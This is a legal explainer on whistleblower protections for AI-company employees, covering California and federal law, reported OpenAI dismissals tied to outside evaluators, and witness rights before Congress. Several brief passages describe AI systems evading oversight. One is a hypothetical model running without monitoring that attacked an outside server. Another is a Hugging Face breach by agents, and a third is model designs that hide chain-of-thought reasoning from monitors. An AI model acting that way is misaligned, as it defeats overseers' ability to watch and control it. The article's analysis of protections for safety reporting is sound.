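The leading Californian case on whistleblower retaliation is *Lawson v. PPG* (2022). Wallen Lawson, a sales manager for the paint manufacturer PPG, said his supervisor had told him to mix slow-selling paint to the wrong colour so that PPG wouldn't have to buy it back from a retailer. He reported this and later lost his job. A federal judge rejected his claim because he couldn't show that the company's stated reason, poor performance, was a pretext. The California Supreme Court held that this was the wrong test. The employee has to show only that the report was probably a contributing factor in the decision. The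 company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision anyway for legitimate reasons. SB 53 uses the same two steps.

Suppose the tester missed two deadlines that spring, and the company dismissed her partly for that and partly for her letter. She would probably lose under the older test, because the deadlines were a genuine reason. Under *Lawson*, she passes the first step, and the company must show it is highly probable that it would have dismissed her for the deadlines alone. It will struggle to show this if it kept colleagues who missed just as many.

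Under the California Legislature's *CA SB497*, in force since 2024, a court presumes retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days of a report that the general law protects, though the company can rebut the presumption. The tester was dismissed after seven weeks, so the presumption helps her, but only if she reported a violation of law. SB 53's protection for reports of danger includes no such presumption. The California Chamber of Commerce and other employer organisations opposed the bill that created the presumption, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497*. One worry is that an employee who expects to be dismissed can file a complaint first to gain protection, but a company with dated records of poor performance can still use them to rebut the presumption.

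Sarbanes-Oxley also uses the contributing-factor test, and in *Murray v. UBS* (2024) the Supreme Court decided that an employee doesn't have to prove the employer meant to retaliate. Trevor Murray, an analyst, said traders had pressed him to skew his research and UBS dismissed him after he complained. An appeals court later ordered a new trial, in 2025, because the trial judge had defined "contributing factor" too loosely for the jury. New York's section 740 doesn't set out a two-step test, and judges there have generally asked employees to disprove the employer's reason.

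A former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI alleges that the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks in its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. He sued in a California state court in June 2026. xAI could defend itself by showing that he made no legally protected report or that it had an independent reason to dismiss him. The law may protect his complaints about bias more readily than those about safety, because discrimination is more often illegal than an unsafe chatbot is.

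In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI identified OpenAI and xAI as the only developers publicly known to have passed SB 53's computing threshold, and only OpenAI as having enough revenue to face the act's stricter duties. On that reading, xAI could not lawfully retaliate against safety staff who reported a catastrophic danger, but at that time it did not have to publish a framework or run an anonymous reporting channel.

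According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and that she had sexually discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. If she had reasonable cause to think the launch was illegal, the timing would count in her favour, and OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her for the alleged discrimination alone. If she objected to a lawful product because she thought it unwise, the general law would not have protected her objection, and OpenAI would not have had to justify the dismissal under that law.

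### How often whistleblowers win

The federal record under Sarbanes-Oxley is discouraging. The law professor Richard Moberly studied more than 700 decisions from the law's first three years and found that employees won 3.6% of cases at the Labor Department's initial stage and 6.5% on appeal to its administrative judges. According to Gitau and colleagues, Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, who had written the whistleblower provision, said in 2010 that the department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases.

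Neither figure is a good forecast for 2026. Many of the dismissed employees lost because they worked for a listed company's private subsidiary, and Congress brought subsidiaries into the law in 2010. Settlements also make the figures harder to interpret, since a company with a bad case often settles before anyone rules on it. Still, many employees in the early cases lost because the law didn't cover them or their reports, before anybody considered why they had been dismissed. An insider can improve her chances of being covered only before she reports, by choosing her words and recipient carefully.

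No comparable figures exist yet for AI staff. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports that covered employees have made under SB 53. The summary will show how many people came forward, but the law doesn't require it to cover what happened to them afterwards.

### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill that Grassley introduced with three Democrats and two other Republicans, would protect the tester much more directly. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide. They could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could also report any security lapse that might let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology.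 They could take their report to a manager, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member of Congress.

"Substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees, so judges have decades of decisions to draw on, and they haven't required a catastrophe. The tester wouldn't have to show a risk of 50 deaths. But the danger must be specific, and Bullock and Arnold expect that fears about highly speculative future harms would probably go unprotected, as would disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. A researcher who reports that AI may one day escape human control wouldn't qualify, but one who reports that a particular model is running this week without monitoring and attacked an outside server last week probably would.

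Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want to remove the words about a failure to respond appropriately. As written, the bill would require the tester to show both that the danger was real and that the company's response was inadequate. Her manager could say he had asked someone to repair the monitoring by Friday, and the parties would then argue over whether that was appropriate. The bill doesn't define "appropriately", and no other federal whistleblower law uses this wording.

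Under the bill, an employee who wins would get her job back, double her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first. She would have 90 days to file a complaint with the Labor Department, because the bill follows the procedure in an aviation whistleblower law. The Legal 500 reports a six-year period, but that limit applies to lawsuits, and she could sue only if the department had failed to decide her complaint within 180 days. Unless Congress adds a longer period for complaints, an employee who waited a year would probably have lost her claim.

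The bill also doesn't mention equity, and a California court recently held that stock options aren't wages. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put engineers' median total pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, of which 44–57% is equity. If a court left equity out, double pay for a lost year would be about $479,000 to $624,000. That is roughly what the engineer would have earned, so the doubling wouldn't punish the employer. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to include equity explicitly.

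Their other proposals would add:

- protection for reporting breaches of state AI laws, since most AI-specific duties are currently in state law;
- a presumption of retaliation within 90 days, and court orders that keep people in their jobs during a case;
- protection for foreign staff whose right to stay in the country depends on their employer;
- a ban on contracts that discourage reporting, even if the company never enforces them;
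- fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue, which would be $50 million for a company earning $5 billion, and criminal penalties for managers who retaliate deliberately.

They also propose protecting disclosures to the public when other channels have failed, the danger is imminent and serious, or reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation. This is their most contestable proposal. The Institute for Law & AI warns that if a law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain its rivals' secrets by hiring their staff, and that publishing details of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it. The bill largely avoids both problems by protecting only reports to officials and within the company. The proposed conditions would exclude classified information, but they would not stop a sincere employee from publishing an unclassified description of how a model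 helped to design a weapon. If Congress protects public warnings, it should at least distinguish between revealing that a danger exists and revealing how to recreate it.

Companies have offered little open resistance. Bullock and Arnold attributed this partly to the low cost of compliance, since a company need only avoid punishing people. Twenty-two groups urged the chairman of the responsible Senate committee to support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but that did not make it law either.

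By early December 2026 Congress had still not enacted the protections. Members were still pushing to add chip-export controls to the year-end defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and the amendment's chances depend on whether negotiators include it in the final text. If they don't, the proposal lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold both chambers, but *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) says divided government makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

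The competing proposals would put whistleblower protection inside much larger laws. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft, has protections that Sayidali and colleagues consider weaker than those in Grassley's bill. Anthropic has also circulated a draft that would protect whistleblowers. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind Anthropic's draft covers only developers that have very large models and either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Grassley's bill has no such threshold, so it would also protect staff at small start-ups.

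Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws on disclosing risks, outside evaluation and incident reporting. This could affect insiders in California even if the state's whistleblower law stayed the same, because that law protects reports of violations. If a federal act replaced the duty to follow a published framework with an equally strict one, the tester could report a breach of federal law instead, and California law would still protect her. If the federal duty were looser, running a model without monitoring might become lawful again, and her report would then lose its current protection.

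## Is an employee protected when speaking to an outside evaluator?

An employee who speaks to an outside evaluator is usually not protected. American whistleblower laws mostly protect reports to managers and public authorities, and a private evaluator such as METR is neither. A developer can tell its staff to cooperate with an evaluator and later decide that one of them did so improperly. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026 say that something like this happened to them, but OpenAI denies it.

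### The OpenAI dismissals

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on OpenAI's safety teams. All three wanted to preserve the "chain of thought", the working notes that many models write while solving a problem, because people can read the notes to check what a model is doing. Over the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid new model designs that produce fewer of these notes, according to The Wall Street Journal. Balesni shared it on OpenAI's internal Slack and wrote a similar proposal. He says that he discussed his version with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy.

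Greenblatt then came into OpenAI as an evaluator, hired by METR to help read the logs of the Hugging Face breach. He was one of the three investigators for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI made Korbak the technical contact for the investigation. Korbak says he wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was an invited investigator and a campaigner on model design in the same few weeks, so OpenAI might have permitted some conversations with him but not others.

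On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak inquiry. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. On some of the phones, the security team found that the researchers had set these chats to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI dismissed the three in simultaneous meetings. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, puts the dismissals two days after OpenAI signed the White House accord on AI, which would make the date 1 October.

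| | What the researcher says OpenAI gave as the reason | The researcher's answer | What OpenAI has said publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations; disappearing messages | He never shared company secrets | Signal was not approved, but was not the only reason |
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR; disappearing messages | Nobody told him what he had said or done, or when | The misconduct went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
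| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She opened one message by mistake, through access she had asked OpenAI to remove, and reported it | The access itself was not a problem |

OpenAI says that all three researchers broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information" more than once (CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). An internal memo that the company gave to NPR states, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns" (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). In an open letter, the three deny being The Information's source and say they dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite" (Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). Greenblatt also denies leaking anything to The Information.

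Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, that it blamed their handling of information, and that Signal played some part. OpenAI has not said publicly what the information was or which rule each researcher broke, and only the researchers have described the exit conversations. Koch argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. That fits the researchers' account, but OpenAI says there was other misconduct, and outsiders can't check this. The newsletter thezvi, though sceptical of OpenAI, points out that a company may have legal and ethical grounds for keeping good reasons for a dismissal private. Publishing accusations about named people, for example, invites a defamation suit.

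Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI on 29 October what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. According to Constantin, they also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked its chief executive to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply by early December, and none of the three appears to have filed a legal claim. The three have until about the start of October 2027 to file a retaliation complaint with California's Labor Commissioner, which has a one-year limit.

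### Is an evaluator a protected recipient?

The tester from the previous section, who found that the software monitoring a powerful model was broken, might tell a METR analyst about it instead of the state attorney general. Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, lists the recipients it recognises, and the closest match is a fellow employee who can investigate the violation. A METR analyst is not a fellow employee, even when working at the company's office on a company laptop. SB 53 is narrower, because the colleague must also be a covered employee.

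Section 1102.5 also does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets. A company that dismissed a researcher for telling an evaluator about a model's design could rely on this exclusion even if a court accepted the evaluator as a recipient of protected disclosures.

Federal wording is a little broader. Sarbanes-Oxley protects a report to a "person working for the employer" who has authority to investigate misconduct, and the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act uses similar language for reports inside the company. An auditor whom the developer hires and pays might count as such a person. METR would qualify less clearly, since it took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation and presents itself as independent. An employee could therefore have less protection when she speaks to a more independent evaluator.

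What an employee tells an evaluator may still reach the government. According to METR, its president gave written testimony to the Senate about the breach on 30 September. Section 1102.5 forbids retaliation against an employee because the employer believes she "may disclose" information to a government agency, so an employee could argue that the company punished her because it feared her information would reach the government. She would need evidence that the company feared disclosure to the government, rather than to competitors or the press.

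### Does the company's permission change the answer?

A company's permission to speak to an evaluator protects an employee from a claim that she broke her confidentiality agreement, at least if she kept to what the company allowed. But the company can generally still dismiss her, even for doing what it asked her to do.

Permission is more useful as evidence. If the company has to prove an independent reason for the dismissal, an email such as "please help METR with the logs" makes it harder to believe that the employee breached its trust. But the company has to prove such a reason only if she first shows that she made a protected report.

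If Balesni's account of his exit call is accurate, he has unusually direct evidence that OpenAI dismissed him for talking to outside safety groups, but no Californian whistleblower law clearly forbids that. What he and Korbak said inside the company may matter more. Balesni took his proposal to a board member, and Korbak says he complained internally that METR wouldn't get enough access. Complaints to managers can be protected, but these may not qualify because a design that makes a model harder to monitor is not in itself illegal.

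SB 53 may help because it requires a large developer's binding safety framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. If a framework promised evaluators certain access, an employee who told her manager that the company was withholding it would be reporting a violation. Korbak's complaint would qualify only if OpenAI's framework made such a promise and he had reasonable cause to think the company was breaking it.

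Wang might instead try sections 1101 and 1102 of the Labor Code, which restrict employers from controlling their employees' political activities. In July she signed the open letter that asked for government help in slowing AI development. But more than a thousand other people at AI companies signed it, and no public evidence connects her signature to the dismissal.

### What may an employer ask to see on a personal phone?

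California limits such requests more than most employees probably realise. Under section 980 of the Labor Code, an employer may not require or even request that an employee:

- disclose a username or password so that the employer can get into her personal social media;
- open her personal social media in the employer's presence;
- divulge its contents.

The definition of social media includes text and instant messages, so it covers Signal.

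Under an exception for investigations, an employer may ask an employee to divulge material that it reasonably believes is relevant to an allegation of misconduct or lawbreaking, and may use it only for that investigation or a related proceeding. OpenAI was investigating a leak and suspected Greenblatt, so a request for copies of the researchers' chats with him probably fits the exception. Asking them to unlock their phones for security officers to look through is harder to justify, since the exception mentions only divulging material. OpenAI could answer that the exception begins "Nothing in this section" and therefore overrides all three bans. Courts have given little guidance on this. An employer may demand the passcode to a phone it issued.

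An employer may not punish an employee for refusing an unlawful request but can still dismiss them for a separate lawful reason. Enforcement is weak because Section 980 contains no penalty of its own and because the legislature specified that the Labor Commissioner need not investigate violations.

An employee whose company asks to see messages on her phone should ask for the request in writing and offer to have her own lawyer pick out the relevant ones. The phone may also hold her conversations with that lawyer or with a regulator, and she could lose legal privilege or her anonymity by showing them to the company. She must not delete anything. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and they are reasonable for ordinary conversation. But the fifteen state attorneys general had already told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach. A company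 under that kind of instruction has good reason to object if messages about the incident delete themselves, and an employee who gets a similar instruction should switch the feature off.

### Why a spoken explanation matters

Korbak says that OpenAI put nothing in writing. California employers must notify departing staff in writing that their employment has ended, but needn't say why. This leaves an employee with only her memory of the exit call, while the company can later choose the best-supported reason with its lawyers' help.

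OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. According to thezvi, he says the company told him explicitly what he had done wrong, which was to share a document about safety with outside researchers to get their comments. OpenAI denied that his security complaints to the board had led to the dismissal. Unlike the three researchers, he could at least argue about a particular document.

Companies also take a risk by explaining themselves only orally, because judges and juries may treat a changing explanation as a sign that the original one was false. OpenAI's initial statement about the three referred to its policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information. A week later its statement mentioned only handling, and its spokeswoman later told the Journal that Wang's access to the email was not the problem. The change may just be loose drafting, but a lawyer for Wang would certainly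 ask about it.

On the day of the dismissal, an employee should write down who said what and email that account to the company, asking it to correct any mistakes. She shouldn't secretly record any dismissal call, because California makes it a crime to record a confidential conversation without everyone's consent. She can also ask for a copy of her personnel records, which the employer must normally supply within 30 days. She should ask before suing, because this right doesn't apply while a related lawsuit is pending.

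### Anthropic's terms and the White House accord

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a more generous arrangement than the one METR had at OpenAI in August. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the redacted content. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

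Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). If the company later accused an employee of talking too freely, the employee could point to this encouragement, which is more than Korbak seems to have had, but it doesn't make METR a protected recipient. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are also off limits. Balesni's proposal was about architecture, so an Anthropic researcher with the same worry about a new design couldn't give METR the details it would need to judge the danger.

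The White House accord may put many more staff in this position. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, pledged on 29 September to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. On 3 December the White House said the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". It gives employees no right to sue if their company punishes them for being frank with the auditor.

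### Closing the gap

Written terms for each interview would be the quickest remedy. METR asked for the ability to interview staff in its July framework (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*), and in October it proposed that the interviews be private. Before each interview, a manager with the authority should confirm in writing which subjects the employee may discuss and on which apps. The evaluator should tell her whether it will name her and whether the company will see its notes. It can't promise complete secrecy, because the conversation isn't legally privileged and a state attorney general could subpoena the notes. The three researchers asked OpenAI for general rules of this kind, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

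A developer could also promise, in its contract with the evaluator, not to retaliate against anyone who takes part in the evaluation. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that someone outside a contract can enforce it only if, among other conditions, a motivating purpose of the parties was to benefit that person. The clause should therefore state that it exists to protect employees and that they may sue to enforce it. Otherwise only the evaluator could enforce it, and an evaluator that depends on the developer for access may hesitate to do so. METR declined to comment to NPR on the OpenAI dismissals.

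Legislators could most reliably fix this by adding evaluators to the list of recipients, for example by protecting reports to "any person the developer has engaged or admitted to assess the safety of its models". This wording covers only people whom companies have already let in, usually under confidentiality agreements, which weakens the objection that it would expose their secrets. A stronger objection is that developers, who choose their evaluators, might respond by admitting fewer of them or picking less critical ones. The protection would work best together with a duty to have an evaluator, which the accord doesn't impose.

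Until then, an employee can protect herself to some extent by making the same report twice. If the tester emails her manager or the state attorney general about the broken monitoring before she speaks to METR, she has a dated report to a recipient the law recognises. The company could still say that it dismissed her for what she told METR, but it would have to prove that her email wasn't the reason.

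## What rights does a witness have before Congress, a city council or an American court?

In a lawsuit, a judge who has no stake in the outcome decides which questions a witness must answer. A congressional committee makes most of its own rules and settles disputes about them itself, so its witnesses have fewer protections.

Suppose the engineer who approved the test with the open route has since resigned, and a House committee investigator calls her. The questioning may end there, or continue through a private interview, a sworn deposition and a televised hearing. State investigators and lawyers in a civil suit may also want her evidence.

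| Setting | Can she refuse? | What may her lawyer do? | Can the company's lawyer be there? | Does lawyer-client privilege apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call with committee staff | Yes | Speak for her | Only if she agrees | She need not answer anything |
| Transcribed interview | Yes, but a subpoena may follow | Whatever the two sides agree | Negotiable | She need not answer anything |
| House deposition | Not under subpoena | Object briefly; tell her not to answer only to preserve a privilege | Usually not, unless she names them as her own lawyer | The committee decides |
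| Congressional hearing | An invitation, yes; a subpoena, no | Advise her on her constitutional rights | Yes, in the audience | The committee decides |
| New York City Council hearing | An invitation, yes; a subpoena, no | Depends on the council's rules | Yes, in the audience | Probably, under state law |
| State attorney general's subpoena | Only with a legal ground, which a judge can test | Attend and object | Usually not, unless they represent her | Yes |
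| Deposition in a civil suit | Only with a legal ground, which a judge can test | Attend and object | Yes, and they may question her | Yes |

### The call and the interview

Congress investigates mostly through informal staff contacts and voluntary requests that the public doesn't see, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026). The engineer can decline a staff member's call or have her lawyer return it. The lawyer can outline what she knows without naming her, and agree with the staff on who will see their notes. Without such an agreement, she should assume that the staff may repeat anything she says.

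Even an informal call with committee staff carries a serious legal risk. Section 1001 of the federal criminal code punishes knowingly false statements in any investigation under a committee's authority, with up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. The witness need not be under oath, and the Congressional Research Service reads the law as covering interviews with staff. An honest mistake isn't a crime, but prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges if they think a false statement was deliberate. The witness should say when she doesn't remember, and her lawyer should correct errors in writing.

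In a transcribed interview, a stenographer records every word. The law firm Covington's guide, *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025), notes that many witnesses testify privately this way, and that the deposition rules technically don't apply because the interview is voluntary. A witness's lawyer can negotiate the subjects, the length, who attends and whether she may correct the transcript. No rule excludes the company's lawyer, so she should settle before the interview whether that lawyer may attend. If she refuses the interview, the committee can subpoena her for a deposition, and both sides will negotiate with that in mind.

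### The deposition

A deposition is private testimony under oath. The House Committee on Rules' *Regulations for the Use of Deposition Authority* allows a witness to bring two "personal, nongovernmental attorneys" and nobody else. Some committees have allowed more lawyers, but others have strictly enforced the limit, according to King & Spalding's *119th Congress House Rules* (2025). The majority and the minority get equal time and question the witness in turns of up to an hour each. The witness may refuse to answer a question only to preserve a privilege, and the chair then rules on the refusal. If the chair orders the witness to answer, only a member of the committee can appeal.

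The House wanted the rule to exclude government agencies' lawyers. Although it seems to keep the company out too, it doesn't stop the engineer from naming the company's lawyer as one of her two. If she does, the committee may well find out, because the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *119th Committee Rules* (2025) require a lawyer to file a notice listing every client they represent in the proceeding. Investigators who see the company and the engineer on the same notice will wonder how freely she can speak.

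Covington reports that the House Committee on Education and the Workforce expressly allows the employer's lawyers to attend if the questions will cover the witness's work. That committee deals with labour law and could easily investigate retaliation against AI staff. Its rule refers to the entity "employing" the witness, so the engineer could argue that her former employer no longer qualifies.

After the deposition, the witness or her lawyer may review the transcript and has five days to suggest changes. Substantive changes need a signed letter giving her reasons. Reviewing and correcting the transcript is worthwhile because members may quote it to her at a hearing.

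These rules could change soon. House committees other than Oversight get their power to take depositions from a resolution that covers only the current Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027. Recent Houses have renewed it, but a witness should ask for the new text. Under the current regulations, nobody has to testify without first receiving a copy. In the Senate, only some committees can take depositions, including Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, the parent of Senator Hawley's subcommittee.

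### The hearing

A witness may turn down an invitation to a public hearing, but ignoring a subpoena from Congress is a crime that carries up to a year in prison. Most House chairs can issue a subpoena without a vote. In the Senate, only the chairs of the Homeland Security committee and its investigations subcommittee can issue one without the senior minority member's consent.

A witness normally can't ask a court to cancel a congressional subpoena in advance. To challenge it, she has to refuse to comply, then raise her objections if the Justice Department prosecutes her or the committee sues to enforce it. The department can decline to prosecute, but she has to decide whether to comply before she knows whether it will. If she can't see how a question relates to the inquiry, she can object, and the committee must explain the connection before anyone can punish her for not answering.

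A witness's lawyer may sit beside her but not answer for her. House rules limit the lawyer to advising on constitutional rights, and some committees expressly prohibit coaching. The witness can't cross-examine other witnesses or call her own. Committees usually allow an opening statement, though she has no right to one. If she lives far away, she may be able to testify by video with the majority leader's approval (Hudiburg, 2025, *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)*).

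She can also ask to testify in private. House committees must close a session if a majority finds that the testimony may "defame, degrade, or incriminate" someone. In *Yellin v. United States* (1963), the Supreme Court overturned a witness's contempt conviction because the committee had not followed its own rule on considering a private session. Her lawyer should therefore make the request in writing before the hearing.

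William Saunders's testimony shows how much a willing witness can say in public. He had worked at OpenAI for three years, and testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in September 2024, about four months after the company released most former staff from their non-disparagement promises. He said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers get around access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He told the senators what they needed to know without explaining how to exploit the weaknesses, so OpenAI would have struggled to argue that he had given away a trade secret.

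### The New York City Council

Three former AI researchers testified to the New York City Council on 5 October 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic in September, appeared in person at the request of the speaker, Julie Menin. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused OpenAI's exit terms, testified remotely, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* (2026).

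OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that the council could subpoena them. SpaceX's AI unit didn't respond to requests or comply with the subpoena that followed, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce it. A company can evidently ignore the council for some time before a court makes it attend.

Coxon mostly gave his judgement of the technology. He said that "we do not know how to control any AI system yet", called for a slowdown, and thought a "kill switch" for rogue systems might help only in the short term. Opinions like these reveal little proprietary information, so the main contractual risk is a non-disparagement clause. A witness who describes a specific incident needs more preparation, because she could reveal a trade secret in public.

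The federal laws on lying to Congress and intimidating its witnesses don't apply at City Hall, but New York has its own laws on perjury and witness tampering. New York employees who face retaliation can rely on section 740, the state's whistleblower law.

### What she told a lawyer

Courts developed lawyer-client privilege through their own decisions, and Congress has long held that such privileges don't bind it. Rapallo (2022), in *House Rules*, argues that no precedent gives the privilege a constitutional basis. He adds that committees routinely accept claims of privilege but insist on keeping the power to overrule them. In deciding on a claim, they weigh how much they need the information, whether they can get it elsewhere, whether a court would uphold the claim, and how cooperative the witness has been.

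The opposing argument relies on one sentence in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), where the Supreme Court remarked that people under congressional subpoena "have long been understood" to keep their common-law privileges. The Congressional Research Service doubts that this created a legal duty, because the remark didn't decide the case and may only describe what committees usually do.

A committee is more likely to ask the engineer about her interview with the company's lawyers than about her talks with her own lawyer. She can't waive the company's privilege, so she should say that the company may claim it, ask the chair to rule, and answer only if the chair orders her to. The transcript will then show that she spoke under compulsion. She can describe the test, the messages and the breach without taking these steps.

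### The right to silence

Committees must respect the Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate oneself. A witness may refuse a question if she reasonably believes that her answer could help to convict her or lead to evidence that could. Innocent people can use the right too. The engineer has good grounds to use it, because a prosecutor might consider computer-crime charges over the test she approved.

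The right against self-incrimination covers only the witness's own criminal liability. She can't use it to protect her manager or the company, or to avoid embarrassment or a civil suit. It also doesn't protect the contents of messages she wrote voluntarily. But producing documents the committee doesn't know she has could amount to admitting that they exist and that she kept them, so she may be able to refuse.

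A witness who wants to stay silent is safer doing so from the start. In court, someone who tells part of a story can lose the right to withhold the rest, and it is unsettled whether this also applies in Congress. In May 2013 Lois Lerner, a federal tax official, told a House committee that she had done nothing wrong and then refused to answer questions. The House held her in contempt the following year. Almost two years after the hearing, the prosecutor declined to bring charges, concluding that she hadn't given up her right.

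A committee that badly wants the engineer's evidence can ask for use immunity, a guarantee that prosecutors won't use her compelled testimony, or evidence derived from it, against her. The U.S. Code's *Court and grand jury proceedings* sets out the steps:

- two-thirds of the full committee, or a majority of the members present in the House or Senate, must approve the request;
- the committee must give the Attorney General at least ten days' notice before making it;
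- the Attorney General can then have the court delay the order for up to twenty days.

The process can therefore take a month. The judge checks only that Congress has followed the steps, and can't refuse the order on the grounds that immunity is unwise. Once the order takes effect, the engineer must answer. Prosecutors may still charge her with lying in that testimony, or use evidence against her that they obtained independently of it. The order also doesn't prevent the company from suing her.

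A party with a narrow committee majority needs votes from the other party to reach two-thirds, though it could go to the full chamber instead. A chair's personal assurance that nobody wants to prosecute a witness gives her no immunity.

### State investigators and civil suits

California's attorney general can require testimony under oath before filing any suit. If a witness objects, the state must ask a judge to order her to answer, and she risks contempt only if she disobeys that order. Congress doesn't offer a witness an outside ruling before she has to choose between answering and risking contempt. The attorney general must respect lawyer-client privilege in full.

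Once a state has sued, its lawyers can also question an insider as a witness in the case. According to the Los Angeles Times, Bonta's office says it doesn't know the full scope of the incidents at OpenAI because the company hasn't answered its detailed questions. That gives the state a good reason to go to former staff directly.

OpenAI's lawyers would be entitled to attend such a deposition and question the witness. They could object to questions about the company's privileged conversations, even though she no longer works there. California law normally limits the questioning to seven hours, but not in cases that a judge has classed as complex. She can ask the judge beforehand to narrow the subpoena or keep technical testimony confidential. She can also invoke her right against self-incrimination. California's courts do not allow anyone to draw conclusions from her silence, though federal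 courts sometimes do in civil cases.

### Can the company punish her for testifying?

Several laws protect testimony itself, but each leaves out something an AI witness might need.

| Law | What it does | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| California Civil Code 47(b) | Blocks defamation and most similar claims over statements in legislative, court and other official proceedings | Dismissal; repeating the statement to the press; some contract claims |
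| 18 U.S.C. 1505 | Makes it a crime to obstruct a congressional inquiry by threats or corrupt means | State and city inquiries |
| 18 U.S.C. 1512 | Makes it a crime to intimidate or corruptly persuade a witness | State and city proceedings; honest legal advice |
| 18 U.S.C. 1513(e) | Makes it a crime to harm someone, including in their job, for telling a law enforcement officer the truth about a federal offence | Testimony to Congress; reports to state officers; dangers that break no federal criminal law |
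| 42 U.S.C. 1985(2) | Lets a witness sue people who conspire to intimidate or injure witnesses in federal court | Congress; most state cases; one person acting alone |

Only federal prosecutors can enforce the three criminal laws. A committee can refer a case to the Justice Department but can't make it prosecute, and the engineer can't sue under them. The maximum penalties are heavy, with up to five years in prison for obstructing Congress, according to FindLaw's *Obstruction of proceedings before departments, agencies, and committees*.

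Under the U.S. Code's *Retaliating against a witness, victim, or an informant*, a manager who fires someone for telling the FBI the truth about a federal crime can be imprisoned for up to ten years. For testimony in an official proceeding, the same section punishes killing, injury and damage to property but doesn't mention dismissal. Firing an engineer who told only a Senate committee about the crime would therefore probably not break this law. The law would cover her if she were fired for also telling the FBI.

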